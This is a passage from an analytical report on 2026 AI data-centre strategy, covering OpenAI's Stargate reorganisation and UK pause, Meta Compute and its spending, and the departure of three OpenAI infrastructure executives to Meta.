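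Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Meta was considering leasing the space and that NVIDIA had helped arrange Meta's talks with Crusoe. NVIDIA had paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit because it wanted its own chips in the new buildings instead of AMD's. There was a real risk that Meta would use AMD's, since it had agreed in February to deploy 6 GW of AMD equipment. Meta declined to comment, and the talks were continuing when Bloomberg published its report.

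Microsoft took the site instead. On 27 March Crusoe announced that it would build two more buildings at Abilene for Microsoft, with a 900 MW power plant beside them (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). Microsoft's lease is for roughly 700 MW, according to The Decoder. By then Crusoe had completed two of the eight buildings for Oracle and OpenAI and expected to finish the other six by the end of the year. Microsoft's two would bring the campus to ten buildings and 2.1 GW.

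The lease made Microsoft, OpenAI's former landlord, its neighbour. Microsoft still owned about 27% of OpenAI, but the two companies were increasingly developing AI separately. The new lease came three weeks after Bloomberg's report, which suggests that the location had no serious problems. Microsoft has far stronger finances than OpenAI, and could take on a site that OpenAI had found difficult or unattractive to finance. Neither Meta nor Crusoe appears to have explained why Meta did not take the site.

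### The March reorganisation

Before OpenAI hired him in November 2025, Katti spent much of his career in academia and then became chief technology and AI officer at Intel, according to Bloomberg's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026). At OpenAI he took charge of choosing chips and planning future compute. The Information reported that he would also develop OpenAI's own data-centre designs, so that its future deals would be based on its hardware needs.

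In mid-March 2026 The Information, citing two people familiar with the changes, reported that OpenAI had appointed new leaders for Stargate after deciding to rent more servers from cloud companies. OpenAI had divided the work into three groups to handle the technical design of data centres, commercial partnerships and site management. Oladimeji (2026) repeats this account in *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset* and reports that Katti oversees the Stargate groups.

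The names and reporting lines come from Deep News, whose text appears to be a translation of The Information's article.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI divided the work | By project | By function |
| Whom the leaders reported to | Greg Brockman | Katti, who reported to Brockman |
| Peter Hoeschele | Ran one of two separate data-centre teams | Led the partnerships group |
| Chris Malone | Ran the other data-centre team | Led technical design jointly with Adrian Caulfield, formerly of Microsoft |
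| Oversight of physical sites | Keith Heyde | Nick Saddock, a former data-centre director at Alphabet, Google's parent company |
| OpenAI's own data centres | One team was responsible for the plans | None of the three groups had this as its stated task |
| Custom chips | Richard Ho, who reported to Brockman | No change |

A team organised by project follows one site or programme through all its stages. In the new structure, one group negotiated with suppliers across all the projects, and another worked out how large the chip clusters should be and where to put them. This structure suits a company that rents from the same few suppliers at many sites. In his public statement on the changes, Katti praised the "powerful ecosystem across clouds, chips, and infrastructure" that the compute team had built, but he didn't explain the changes.

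Hoeschele's group, called Ecosystems and Partnerships for Industrial Compute (Epic), managed the cloud agreements with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon and the deals with the chip companies AMD and Cerebras. The Cerebras deal, which OpenAI confirmed in January 2026, was worth $10 billion and covered 750 MW of capacity through 2028.

Earlier reporting offers some support for this account of Hoeschele's position. Tom's Hardware, summarising The Information's February report, described the heads of data centres and of industrial compute as reporting to Katti. In 2025 Data Centre Magazine gave Hoeschele's title as vice president of industrial compute, so he was probably already reporting to Katti before the March reorganisation. Both accounts go back to The Information, so this isn't independent confirmation. Only Deep News' version names him as head of Epic.

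After the change, Hoeschele no longer reported to OpenAI's president, and other people were in charge of design and of the sites. But the partnerships group managed the contracts OpenAI's compute depended on, and the decision to rent made those contracts more important, so the change was not clearly a demotion. No public statement shows how Hoeschele saw it, and he left within about a month.

Heyde had strongly supported building in-house, according to The Deep Dive, and had left quietly before the reorganisation. His departure fits the change of strategy, but neither he nor OpenAI seems to have given that as the reason. Saddock, who replaced him, worked with construction firms and network teams to bring servers online as quickly as possible in data centres that other companies were building for OpenAI.

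### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, around the time of President Trump's state visit to Britain. Its partners were NVIDIA and Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out AI servers. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) said the company would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026 and might expand to 31,000 over time. An offtake agreement is a promise to buy what a supplier will produce, so OpenAI had said it would consider renting chips from Nscale but had not committed to renting any.

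The project would have let OpenAI run its models in Britain for customers who need their data to stay in the country, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. OpenAI named one site, Cobalt Park, near Newcastle in north-east England. The government had included the site in an AI Growth Zone, an area chosen for data-centre development. In July 2025, OpenAI and the government had signed a non-binding agreement to cooperate.

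The plan was small by Stargate's standards. A single building at Abilene holds 50,000 GPUs, more than the British project's long-term maximum of 31,000. At Fortune's prices, the first 8,000 GPUs would cost $200 million to $320 million, and all 31,000 would cost about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. At Abilene's ratio of about 3 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling, the first 8,000 would draw roughly 24 MW and all 31,000 roughly 93 MW.

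On 9 April 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing Stargate UK, a data centre project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes its statement that it would go ahead under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy". OpenAI said it was still exploring the project and gave no date for a decision.

British industrial electricity costs more than four times as much as American, according to The Next Web. Britain's high prices were already well known when OpenAI announced the project. In the earlier estimate for one gigawatt, electricity made up about a ninth of the yearly cost, so quadrupling its price would raise the total by about a third. That is a serious disadvantage for work that OpenAI could do anywhere, but it matters less for customers who need a British site and may pay extra for it. Getting a grid connection may be harder than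 paying for the power. The Next Web reports that a connection takes three to eight years, while a building takes 18 to 24 months.

OpenAI did not say which regulation it meant. Journalists took it to be copyright law, especially whether companies may train AI models on copyrighted works without permission. The British government had favoured allowing this unless the owner of a work opted out. Most respondents to its consultation rejected the idea, and in late March the government adopted a holding position that didn't allow it. The connection with Stargate UK is weak, because the dispute was mainly about training models and OpenAI had described a project for running them. In Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, said that citing regulation was "laughable", since the rest of Europe had similar copyright issues. He thought energy costs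 and overstretched global investment plans were more likely reasons.

Others also suspected that OpenAI's finances mattered more than British policy. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, accepted that the stated concerns were real but doubted that they fully explained the pause. He said that OpenAI had reason to reduce its risks as its IPO approached, and that the pause might also put pressure on ministers to offer clearer support. Bloomberg also linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to control its spending before the listing.

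OpenAI probably paused the British project because a small and expensive site abroad had become a low priority. A simple shortage of money is not a convincing explanation, because OpenAI had just raised $122 billion and the first 8,000 chips would have cost a tiny fraction of that, even if it had bought them outright. The pause was separate from the decision to stop building data centres, since OpenAI had only ever planned to rent in Britain.

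There was little to pause. OpenAI was to consider taking its first GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, which had already ended. Computer Weekly found that Cobalt Park had about 35 MW of data-centre capacity, with no planning applications for more and no construction under way.

The British government called the decision disappointing and said it was still talking to OpenAI, according to The Next Web. A government spokesperson quoted in Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* said the AI sector had attracted more than £100 billion in private investment since the government took office. The quoted reply did not mention electricity prices or copyright. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat science spokesperson, called the pause a "wake-up call" on energy prices and infrastructure, and the Conservative Ben Spencer said Britain risked becoming uncompetitive.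 Clive Lewis, a Labour MP, accused his own party's government of putting announcements ahead of delivery.

The project was still on hold in July, when the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing it. Stan (2026) adds in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where a supercomputer was supposed to stand. The yard was probably at Loughton, Essex, where Nscale was planning a supercomputer for Microsoft.

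Nscale's troubles at Loughton, a separate project, show how hard it has been for the company to build in Britain. Microsoft withdrew from the project in October 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions*, 2026). Nscale had expected electricity there by the end of the year but then learned that it would have to wait until the 2030s, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026). The company blamed a grid problem across London, which it said did not affect its other contracts, and said it was looking at other British sites for expansion. Nscale lost $1 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026.

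The energy regulator, Ofgem, has proposed a deposit to discourage speculative data-centre projects from holding places in the queue for grid connections. A large project would pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt and get the money back once it was connected. If the rule applied to all 93 MW of Stargate UK, the deposit would be between £22 million and £66 million. As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have announced whether it will restart or cancel Stargate UK.

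## Meta's new compute organisation and its budget, January to April 2026

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was building more data centres while OpenAI was putting off its own. Meta already ran data centres around the world and earned enough from advertising to pay for much of the expansion, but its AI models were a weakness.

### Catching up in AI

Meta fell behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, according to Goldman (2026). Its most advanced model, Llama 4, had a muted reception (SiliconANGLE, *Meta Platforms creates new organization to lead its AI infrastructure buildout*, 2026). Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began rebuilding the company's AI work around a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited researchers from competitors.

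In late June 2025, Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported that Meta had hired four researchers from OpenAI: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Gurman and Wagner did not name their sources because Meta had not announced the hires. Daniel Gross and the investor Nat Friedman were also joining Meta. Gross had run Safe Superintelligence, a start-up he co-founded with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist.

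OpenAI had hired Heyde and Malone, who knew how to equip and run data centres, from Meta. Until then Meta had hired researchers from OpenAI, but in hiring Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan it would be recruiting data-centre staff as well.

The rebuilding had produced little that outsiders could judge by January 2026. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 28 January, Zuckerberg said the new division was about six months old and would release its first models in the coming months. He expected them to be good, but thought they would matter mainly for showing how quickly Meta was improving. He also explained why Meta was training its own models, which requires compute, instead of using other companies' models. He guessed that other developers would not always offer their best models to everyone, partly for competitive reasons and partly for safety.

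### Who runs Meta Compute

Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute on 12 January 2026 in a post on Threads and Facebook. He wrote that Meta was aiming for tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade and eventually for hundreds or more. He put two executives, Santosh Janardhan and Daniel Gross, in charge. They were to work closely with Dina Powell McCormick, whose appointment as Meta's president and vice chairman became public the same day.

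| | Background | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Santosh Janardhan | Formerly at Google; Meta's head of global infrastructure | Technical architecture, software, Meta's own chips, and the construction and operation of its data centres and networks |
| Daniel Gross | Co-founder of Safe Superintelligence; joined Meta in 2025 | A new group for long-term capacity planning, supplier partnerships, industry analysis and business modelling |
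| Dina Powell McCormick | Formerly at the bank Goldman Sachs and in two Republican administrations | Partnerships with governments and investors to build and finance infrastructure |

w.media's *Meta launches Meta Compute to scale AI infrastructure push* (2026) is the main source for these responsibilities, and Axios' *Meta launches new "Meta Compute" initiative to build AI infrastructure* gives a similar account. The Information later wrote that Janardhan and Gross had both begun reporting directly to Zuckerberg.

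Janardhan kept most of his existing work. The main change was Gross's group, which separated long-term planning from the daily work of building and running data centres. There is a practical case for this, because sites take years to secure and managers trying to open a data centre this year have little time to work out what the company will need in 2029.

*Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant* (Goldman, 2026) describes the questions Gross's group had to answer: how much computing power Meta would need years ahead, where to build it, how to get scarce chips and energy, and what the investment would do for the business. Gross was recruiting for the group on X, where he asked for people with backgrounds in areas including supply chains, commodities, semiconductors, energy, Excel and prediction markets. Lane Dilg, a former head of infrastructure policy at OpenAI, said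 Meta had come to treat infrastructure as an investment portfolio rather than simply a cost.

Gross had bought compute before, but on a much smaller scale. He and Friedman had assembled the Andromeda Cluster, which they offered cheaply to the start-ups they invested in. It had more than 4,000 GPUs, about a twelfth as many as a single building at Abilene holds.

Powell McCormick's job extended beyond Meta Compute, as she joined the team that runs the whole company. She had served on Meta's board and, at Goldman Sachs, had led the business that advised governments on their investments. Meta (2026) said she would work with the compute and infrastructure teams, look for new "strategic capital partnerships" and find ways for the company to invest more over the long term. The investor Umesh Padval told Goldman that her political background could also help Meta get approvals faster.

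Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights and Strategy, called Meta's announcement of the new organisation "kind of a head scratcher", since the company was already one of the largest builders of data centres. He concluded that Zuckerberg wanted to show investors and employees that Meta was still a serious contender. That may well have been one purpose, but Zuckerberg also changed who reported to him and created a planning group, which he would not have needed to do just for publicity.

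### How firm the gigawatt goal was

Fierce Network's *New Meta Compute initiative has lofty goals* said that Meta's plan for "tens of gigawatts" dwarfed OpenAI's Stargate. That is true of Stargate's original 10 GW target, but by November 2025 OpenAI's commitments had reached about 30 GW, which is also in the tens of gigawatts.

Meta's goal was also much less definite than a set of contracts. At about $50 billion per gigawatt, even 20 GW would cost $1 trillion, several times what Meta planned to spend in 2026. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), an analyst raised the goal and asked whether spending would stay as high relative to the size of the business. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, replied that Meta wanted "the option of having a lot more compute" and that it was too early to say how much. She described Meta Compute as a way to find future shortages and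 high costs early and prepare for them. She said chips were the first concern, and that energy was not a near-term bottleneck but could become one.

Meta was already building several large sites. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Prometheus, as a gigawatt-scale supercluster. Another, Hyperion, was in Louisiana. On 11 February Meta broke ground on a 1 GW campus in Lebanon, Indiana, which it expected to open at the end of 2027 or early in 2028. The cost reported in *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) is far below $50 billion, so it probably leaves out most of the chips.

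Two weeks later Meta agreed to deploy 6 GW of equipment based on AMD's processors over five years, starting in the second half of 2026. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, put the value at "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026). The agreement was therefore worth at least $60 billion.

### Where the three might fit

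Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan did work at OpenAI that closely resembles what Zuckerberg assigned to Gross. This comparison is an inference from job descriptions and doesn't establish which team Meta hired them for.

Hoeschele is the best match. His last group at OpenAI reportedly managed the company's agreements with cloud companies and chip suppliers, which is almost exactly what "supplier partnerships" means. One of those agreements, with AMD, was also for about 6 GW, so he had experience with a deal very similar to the one Meta had just signed. Since about the end of 2022, he had also been asking how much compute OpenAI would need, a question Gross's group had to answer for Meta.

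Hemani's work on computing strategy and business development also suits Gross's group. His earlier experience financing infrastructure would be just as useful to Powell McCormick, who was looking for outside investors.

Saharan is harder to place. His technical background could be useful in planning capacity or in Janardhan's organisation, which designs and runs the systems.

The resemblance is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any company trying to obtain several gigawatts needs people who can plan capacity and negotiate for it. But Gross's group is still the most likely destination, at least for Hoeschele and Hemani, because Meta had created it for this work only three months earlier, Gross was openly recruiting, and few people anywhere had done such work at this scale.

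### What the $135 billion included

On 28 January Meta (2026) forecast capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. That range covered the whole company, not only AI, and included principal payments on finance leases.

Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase on credit, because the tenant gets most of the benefits of owning the asset. Each payment covers some interest and repays some of the principal, the amount owed. Meta adds only the principal repayments to its capital expenditure, and so far they have been a small part of the total.

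| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases of property and equipment | $37.3 billion | $69.7 billion | No separate figure |
| Principal payments on finance leases | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion | No separate figure |
| Total | $39.2 billion | $72.2 billion | $115–135 billion |
| Increase on the previous year | | 84% | 59–87% |

Meta attributed the expected increase to Meta Superintelligence Labs and its core business, but did not say how much was due to each. It might not be possible to separate the spending cleanly, because the core business also uses AI models to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta doubled the number of GPUs it used to train one of its main advertising models. The Indiana campus may also serve both AI projects and the social media business.

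The forecast also excluded some of Meta's AI spending, such as rent for cloud servers and researchers' salaries. Those costs are part of a separate forecast of $162 billion to $169 billion in total expenses for 2026. Adding the two forecasts would count the cost of some assets twice, because total expenses include depreciation, a yearly charge that spreads the cost of buildings and servers over their useful lives. Meta's depreciation and amortisation came to $18.6 billion in 2025.

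Li gave several reasons for the unusually wide range: the year was only four weeks old, the prices and availability of servers, memory and storage were changing, and Meta did not yet know when it would sign leases for future capacity or how large they would be. Meta raised the range to $125–145 billion later in April, mainly because components had become more expensive (Meta, 2026), and narrowed it to $130–145 billion in July (Meta, 2026).

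Axios also describes a pledge by Meta to invest $600 billion in American infrastructure and jobs by 2028. Goldman presents the same figure as Meta's planned spending on AI infrastructure over two years. Axios' description is safer to rely on, because Meta's capital expenditure for 2025 and the highest January forecast for 2026 total only $207 billion, some of which would go to projects outside the United States.

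### Why Meta was building early

Meta was short of compute. In October 2025 Meta (2025) told investors that its needs had grown well beyond what it had expected three months earlier. In January Li said demand within the company had risen faster than supply. She expected the shortage to last through much of 2026, until more of Meta's own facilities opened late in the year.

The new budget could provide only limited help with this. Li said much of the 2026 capital expenditure was for capacity that would not start running until 2027 or later. To get more compute sooner, Meta was signing contracts with cloud companies, some of which had servers ready to use.

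She justified the longer-term projects by their "option value". Meta didn't know how much compute it would need in 2028, but if it waited to find out, it would be too late to build. The argument is strongest for land, power and buildings, which take longest to secure but account for less than a third of the cost of a finished data centre. If demand was low, Meta could postpone buying the chips, but it would still have paid for the sites, and a lease or purchase agreement would be harder to get out of.

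Meta could also use extra compute in its advertising business, which was already profitable. Li said its largest advertising models could still benefit from more compute. Improvements to those models and to how they learn from people's behaviour had raised clicks on Facebook advertisements by 3.5% in the last quarter of 2025. This lowers the risk that new servers would stand idle, though it doesn't show that advertising could make good use of tens of gigawatts.

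### Investors' doubts

On the day Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, wrote, "Watch ROIC crash." ROIC is return on invested capital, the profit a company makes on the money put into it. Burry thought Meta was throwing away its great advantage, its ability to make enormous profits without owning much.

Meta's accounts partly support his argument. In 2025 its operating profit grew by 20%, to $83.3 billion, while the value of its property and equipment grew by 45%, to $176.4 billion. Operating profit per dollar of year-end property and equipment fell from 57 cents in 2024 to 47 cents in 2025. This rough measure may overstate the decline, because some of the new data centres had not yet opened.

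Analysts asked Li similar questions. Meta had promised only that operating profit would be higher in 2026 than in 2025. Youssef Squali of Truist Securities pointed out that if profit stayed level while revenue grew by 20%, the operating margin would fall from 41% to the mid-30s. Li answered that Meta did not aim for a particular margin, and that profits could come under pressure when there was a lot to invest in.

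Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked whether Meta would still have positive free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure. Li said the business would generate enough cash to support the investment but gave no forecast. Meta's operations generated $115.8 billion in cash in 2025, which would barely cover the bottom of the new range and fall $19 billion short of the top. If that cash grew by 27%, as it did in 2025, it would reach about $147 billion and cover the whole range.

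Zuckerberg told analysts little about how much the new AI products would earn. He warned them that his answers might be "somewhat unfulfilling" and said advertising would remain by far the most important source of growth for the next couple of years. Meta's shares still rose by about 5% in after-hours trading. Meta had also just reported higher revenue than analysts expected, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean investors approved of the spending.

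### How Meta and OpenAI paid for capacity

| | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $201 billion in 2025 | About $13 billion, as reported in autumn 2025 |
| Main source of money | Advertising profits | Investors, who put in $122 billion in early 2026 |
| Data centres | Owns many, leases others and rents cloud servers | Rents nearly all its capacity |
| Main reason for renting | To get capacity sooner | To avoid the high cost of borrowing for its own sites |
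| Use of outside finance | Bonds, and separate companies that own some large sites | Mostly indirect, through landlords and cloud companies that borrow |

Advertising provided about 98% of Meta's revenue. Meta's profits allow it to start a data centre without first persuading a lender that it can pay the rent, a requirement that had stopped OpenAI in 2025. Li preferred Meta's own data centres for the long term because they are more efficient and Meta can design them for its own needs. She valued cloud capacity mainly for its speed.

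Meta was starting to rely more on outside financing. It raised $29.9 billion in long-term debt in the last quarter of 2025, ending the year with $58.7 billion of debt and $81.6 billion in cash and securities. Li said further borrowing might eventually push its debt above its cash and securities. Separate companies carried the debt for some of its large sites, such as Hyperion. Meta also bought back no shares in the fourth quarter, after spending $26 billion on buybacks earlier in the year, because it put investment in AI first.

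Meta's signed leases were growing especially fast. At the end of 2025 it had $103.8 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, according to the *Leases* note in its annual report. By 31 March 2026 the figure was $182.9 billion, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). Meta had also committed to $237.7 billion of other purchases, mostly cloud capacity, servers and data centres and some consumer hardware, and it added about $24 billion in April.

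Meta's lease and purchase obligations at the end of March came to about $420 billion, roughly twice its revenue for 2025. OpenAI's agreement with Oracle alone was worth more than twenty times OpenAI's annual revenue. Meta could meet its obligations far more easily than OpenAI could, but it needed many of the same skills to manage them. In the three months before Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan left OpenAI, the value of Meta's leases that had not yet begun rose by $79 billion, more than Meta's capital expenditure for all of 2025.

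## The departures and how they were reported, 9 to 11 April 2026

Anissa Gardizy of The Information first reported the departures on Thursday 9 April 2026. She wrote that three senior executives who had helped launch Stargate had left OpenAI or would leave in the coming days, but did not name Meta. Smith's retelling, *OpenAI Stargate Leaders Depart as Firm Pivots to $600B Compute Rental Plan*, adds that they were leaving together for "a new, unnamed company". On Friday Gardizy discussed the story on The Information's daily video programme, which advertised the segment as covering an "intensifying war for data center talent".

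Bloomberg named Meta that evening. Its report is time-stamped 1:04 a.m. UTC on Saturday 11 April, which was 9:04 p.m. on Friday in New York. Bloomberg credited The Information with the news of the departures but attributed the destination to its own sources, who asked for anonymity because the move wasn't public yet.

| Claim | First reported by | Sources | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
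| Hoeschele had already left OpenAI | The Information, 9 April | One person with direct knowledge | OpenAI thanked him and wished him well |
| Hemani and Saharan had told colleagues they were leaving | The Information, 9 April | Two other people | OpenAI thanked them in the same statement |
| All three were going to the same company | The Information, according to later articles | The later articles don't say | None, though Bloomberg's report agrees |
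| The company was Meta | Bloomberg, 10 April | People familiar with the matter | None |

OpenAI's statement leaves little doubt that the three were leaving. The evidence that they went to Meta is weaker, because it comes from people whose names and positions Bloomberg withheld. Bloomberg is still probably right, because it cited more than one person, and neither Meta nor any of the three appears to have denied the report in the eight months since. In October, Constantin (2026) stated as fact in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* that Hoeschele had left for Meta with two colleagues, but cited no one at Meta.

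The news came out on Thursday 9 April. Hoeschele had left by then, perhaps days or weeks earlier. Hemani and Saharan were apparently still working out their last days that Thursday, although Bloomberg wrote that The Information had reported all three as gone. According to Bloomberg's headline, the three "plan to join" Meta, but *Three senior OpenAI infrastructure executives join Meta*, an article on an Indian trade site, says they had already "switched sides". The article retells Bloomberg's report at some length but gives no job titles or starting dates.

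### What the companies said

OpenAI sent The Information a short statement, which *OpenAI's Stargate lead Peter Hoeschele exits with two senior leaders* reproduces. The company said it was grateful for the three employees' contributions and wished them "the very best in what comes next". It did not say where they were going or why. Outlook Business' *The Stargate Shift* (2026) is probably referring to this statement when it reports that OpenAI expressed appreciation for the three but did not comment on the hires.

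OpenAI also pointed to its appointment of Sachin Katti as head of industrial compute. Katti had joined about five months earlier, so OpenAI had not hired him in response to the departures. Mentioning him reassured readers that a senior executive was still in charge, but did not explain who would take over the three men's work. Katti could not be reached, according to GMT8 Press' *OpenAI executive Peter Hoeschele leaves the company* (2026).

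The company indicated it did not plan to replace Hoeschele directly. This could mean his job had become less important, or that Katti and the remaining managers could divide it among themselves. A later remark supports the second reading. According to Constantin, when Uday Ruddarraju took over from Katti in October, he praised Katti for "maintaining the commercial partnerships". Partnerships had been Hoeschele's responsibility, so Katti may have taken over much of that work.

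*Three senior OpenAI infrastructure executives join Meta* reports that OpenAI also said it remained focused on hiring for its infrastructure plans. By the company's account, therefore, leaving Hoeschele's job empty was not part of a general hiring freeze.

Hoeschele, Hemani, Saharan and a Meta spokesperson all declined to comment. Companies and new recruits often refuse to discuss a move before they announce it, so their silence isn't evidence against Bloomberg's report. However, no announcement seems to have followed.

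### Mistakes in later accounts

Several articles said that the three were joining a startup. Munene, in *OpenAI Reshapes Compute Team as Three Executives Exit and Stargate UK Pauses*, reported that all three were set to join "the same startup". *OpenAI’s Stargate lead Peter Hoeschele exits with two senior leaders* also referred to a "new startup" and to what the three would build next. The mistake probably came from the phrase "new company", which can mean a newly founded company or a new employer. Bloomberg's report a day later ruled out a newly founded company, but the earlier articles remained online.

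A reader who believed the reports that the three executives were founding a company would misunderstand the move. A new company might have planned to compete with OpenAI's suppliers or sell services to OpenAI, but the executives were joining Meta, an established competitor that was already short of compute and knew how to build data centres.

Another mistake appeared in October, when Constantin wrote that Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, had named Keith Heyde and Shamez Hemani as the two colleagues who left with Hoeschele. This leaves out Saharan, whom both April reports name, and adds Heyde, whom neither mentions. Heyde had left before OpenAI reorganised its data-centre teams in March.

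The confusion may have come from coverage of Chris Malone's departure in August. Oladimeji wrote then that Heyde had also left OpenAI earlier in the year, and in the next sentence that Hoeschele had departed "around the same time". A hurried reader could conclude that the two had left together. Heyde had also worked at Meta before joining OpenAI, so a return would sound plausible.

Articles also disagreed about which part of Meta the three were joining. The Outlook Business headline places them in Meta Superintelligence Labs, but the article says only that Meta was building compute to support that division. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, connects them with Meta's new compute unit. That is more likely given their work at OpenAI, but neither article identifies anyone who knew what their jobs would be.

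### Why they may have left

None of the three appears to have given a reason in public, so every explanation offered so far is an inference from what was happening at the two companies. Outlook Business's passage headed "Reason Behind Departure" only describes how important their work at OpenAI had been. Smith, whose page is labeled "AI-Generated", presents the departures as part of OpenAI's move to renting.

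OpenAI's shift from building data centres to renting them may explain the departures. GMT8 Press reported that Hoeschele belonged to the original Stargate team, whose purpose was to help OpenAI build and operate its own data centres. Someone who had joined to do that might well have lost interest after the shift, especially if another company would let him build.

But Hoeschele stayed for months after the change. In January 2026 he went to Hawaii for the Pacific Telecommunications Council's annual conference, where the data-centre industry typically begins its deal talks for the year. The Information reported that OpenAI brought a sizeable delegation, including "a large number of lawyers". He was evidently still representing the company at an event where it looked for sites and suppliers, and renting made that work more important. The change of strategy better explains the departure of Heyde,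 who had strongly supported building in-house. It is least convincing as an explanation for the departure of Saharan, who had come from Microsoft's cloud business and knew rented servers well.

Hoeschele, along with other executives, had also moved from reporting to Greg Brockman to reporting to Katti, according to GMT8 Press. This followed Brockman's announcement on 10 November 2025 that Katti would work "on designing and building our compute infrastructure", reported in Bloomberg Law's *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI* (2025). The March reorganisation narrowed Hoeschele's job further, and The Information reported his departure about three weeks after news of the reorganisation.

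The timing is consistent with the executives leaving because their manager changed, and there is a similar case. Malone also went from reporting to Brockman to reporting to Katti, and OpenAI had divided up his responsibilities before he left in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. Neither he nor OpenAI gave a reason. The two cases are suggestive but too few to show that the change of manager was the cause, and many executives accept a new manager.

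It is also unclear how far this explanation applies to Hemani and Saharan, because no published account shows whom they reported to before or after Katti arrived. If they worked for Hoeschele, they may have left out of loyalty to him, which would make Katti's appointment only an indirect cause.

Meta's own plans explain more. Meta Compute was three months old, and Daniel Gross was openly recruiting for it. One employer with openings for all three would explain why they joined it at about the same time. Three months is also a reasonable time to approach senior people at a competitor, agree terms and let them resign.

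It is doubtful that Meta offered a larger programme, though this is often said. Meta forecast up to $135 billion in capital expenditure for 2026, not far above the average of $120 billion a year that OpenAI planned to spend on compute. The figures aren't strictly comparable, and OpenAI's spending would probably start lower and rise. Even so, nobody needed to leave OpenAI to work on a very large programme. OpenAI described its early lead in securing compute as an advantage over its competitors.

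Meta had the advantage of being able to pay. Lenders' terms had constrained Hoeschele's team at OpenAI, and a dealmaker may prefer to work for a company whose commitment to pay satisfies lenders. This is the most convincing reason for choosing Meta, although it doesn't show that any of the three wanted to leave OpenAI before Meta approached him.

Meta released its new AI model too late for the release to have persuaded them. Mark Zuckerberg presented Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, on 8 April, as The Information noted in its newsletter that day. By the next day, Hoeschele had left OpenAI and the other two had told their colleagues they were leaving. Meta may have shown recruits the model privately, but there is no evidence that it did.

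Pay could have mattered to all three. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had offered packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and even billions. Its recruits included Andrew Tulloch, who left Thinking Machines, a startup that had raised about $2 billion. But those offers went to people who develop AI models, and no report gives a figure for Hoeschele, Hemani or Saharan. Data-centre managers usually earn far less than star researchers, though a good dealmaker can save a company much more than a very generous salary.

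In late March, Meta disclosed new stock grants for senior executives that pay out in full only if the company's market value rises above $9.4 trillion by 2031, according to The Information. That is more than six times its value at the time, which was about $1.5 trillion. The grants show that Meta was willing to promise enormous rewards, but no report says that the three executives were to receive any.

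OpenAI's shares may have given them a reason to stay, because the company might go public before the end of the year. Employees of young technology companies usually receive part of their pay in shares, and often give up any they have not yet earned when they leave. Hoeschele, a longtime employee, may already have earned most of his. Whether any of them gained financially by leaving depends on what each man held and what Meta offered, which is not known.

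The executives may also have left because OpenAI was restraining its spending before the listing. On 5 April The Information reported that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, was concerned about whether OpenAI was ready to go public and could afford the servers it had committed to pay for. If executives who sign such commitments expected Friar to block more of these deals, they had a reason to look for other jobs.

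OpenAI's leaders also seemed to be trying to bring the wider company under control. In March Fidji Simo, a senior executive, told employees to focus on business customers and cut down on "side quests". On 3 April Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, would move to special projects. Two other top executives were going on leave for health reasons. With so many changes at the top, the three may have wondered who would make decisions about compute in a year.

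But compute was still important to OpenAI. Even the reduced plan required it to secure several times the capacity it had, and a company worried about its commitments needs people who can negotiate good terms even more. Scaling back the plan may have made the work more frustrating, which could explain why the executives chose to leave. It doesn't explain why OpenAI would want to lose them, and nothing in the company's statement suggests that it did.

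These explanations could all be true. Hoeschele could have disliked his new position, wanted to work for a company with more money and received a better offer. Meta's recruitment is the best supported explanation because it applies to all three men and accounts for where they went. The added layer of management may have made Hoeschele easier to recruit, but that is only a guess.

### The pause of Stargate UK

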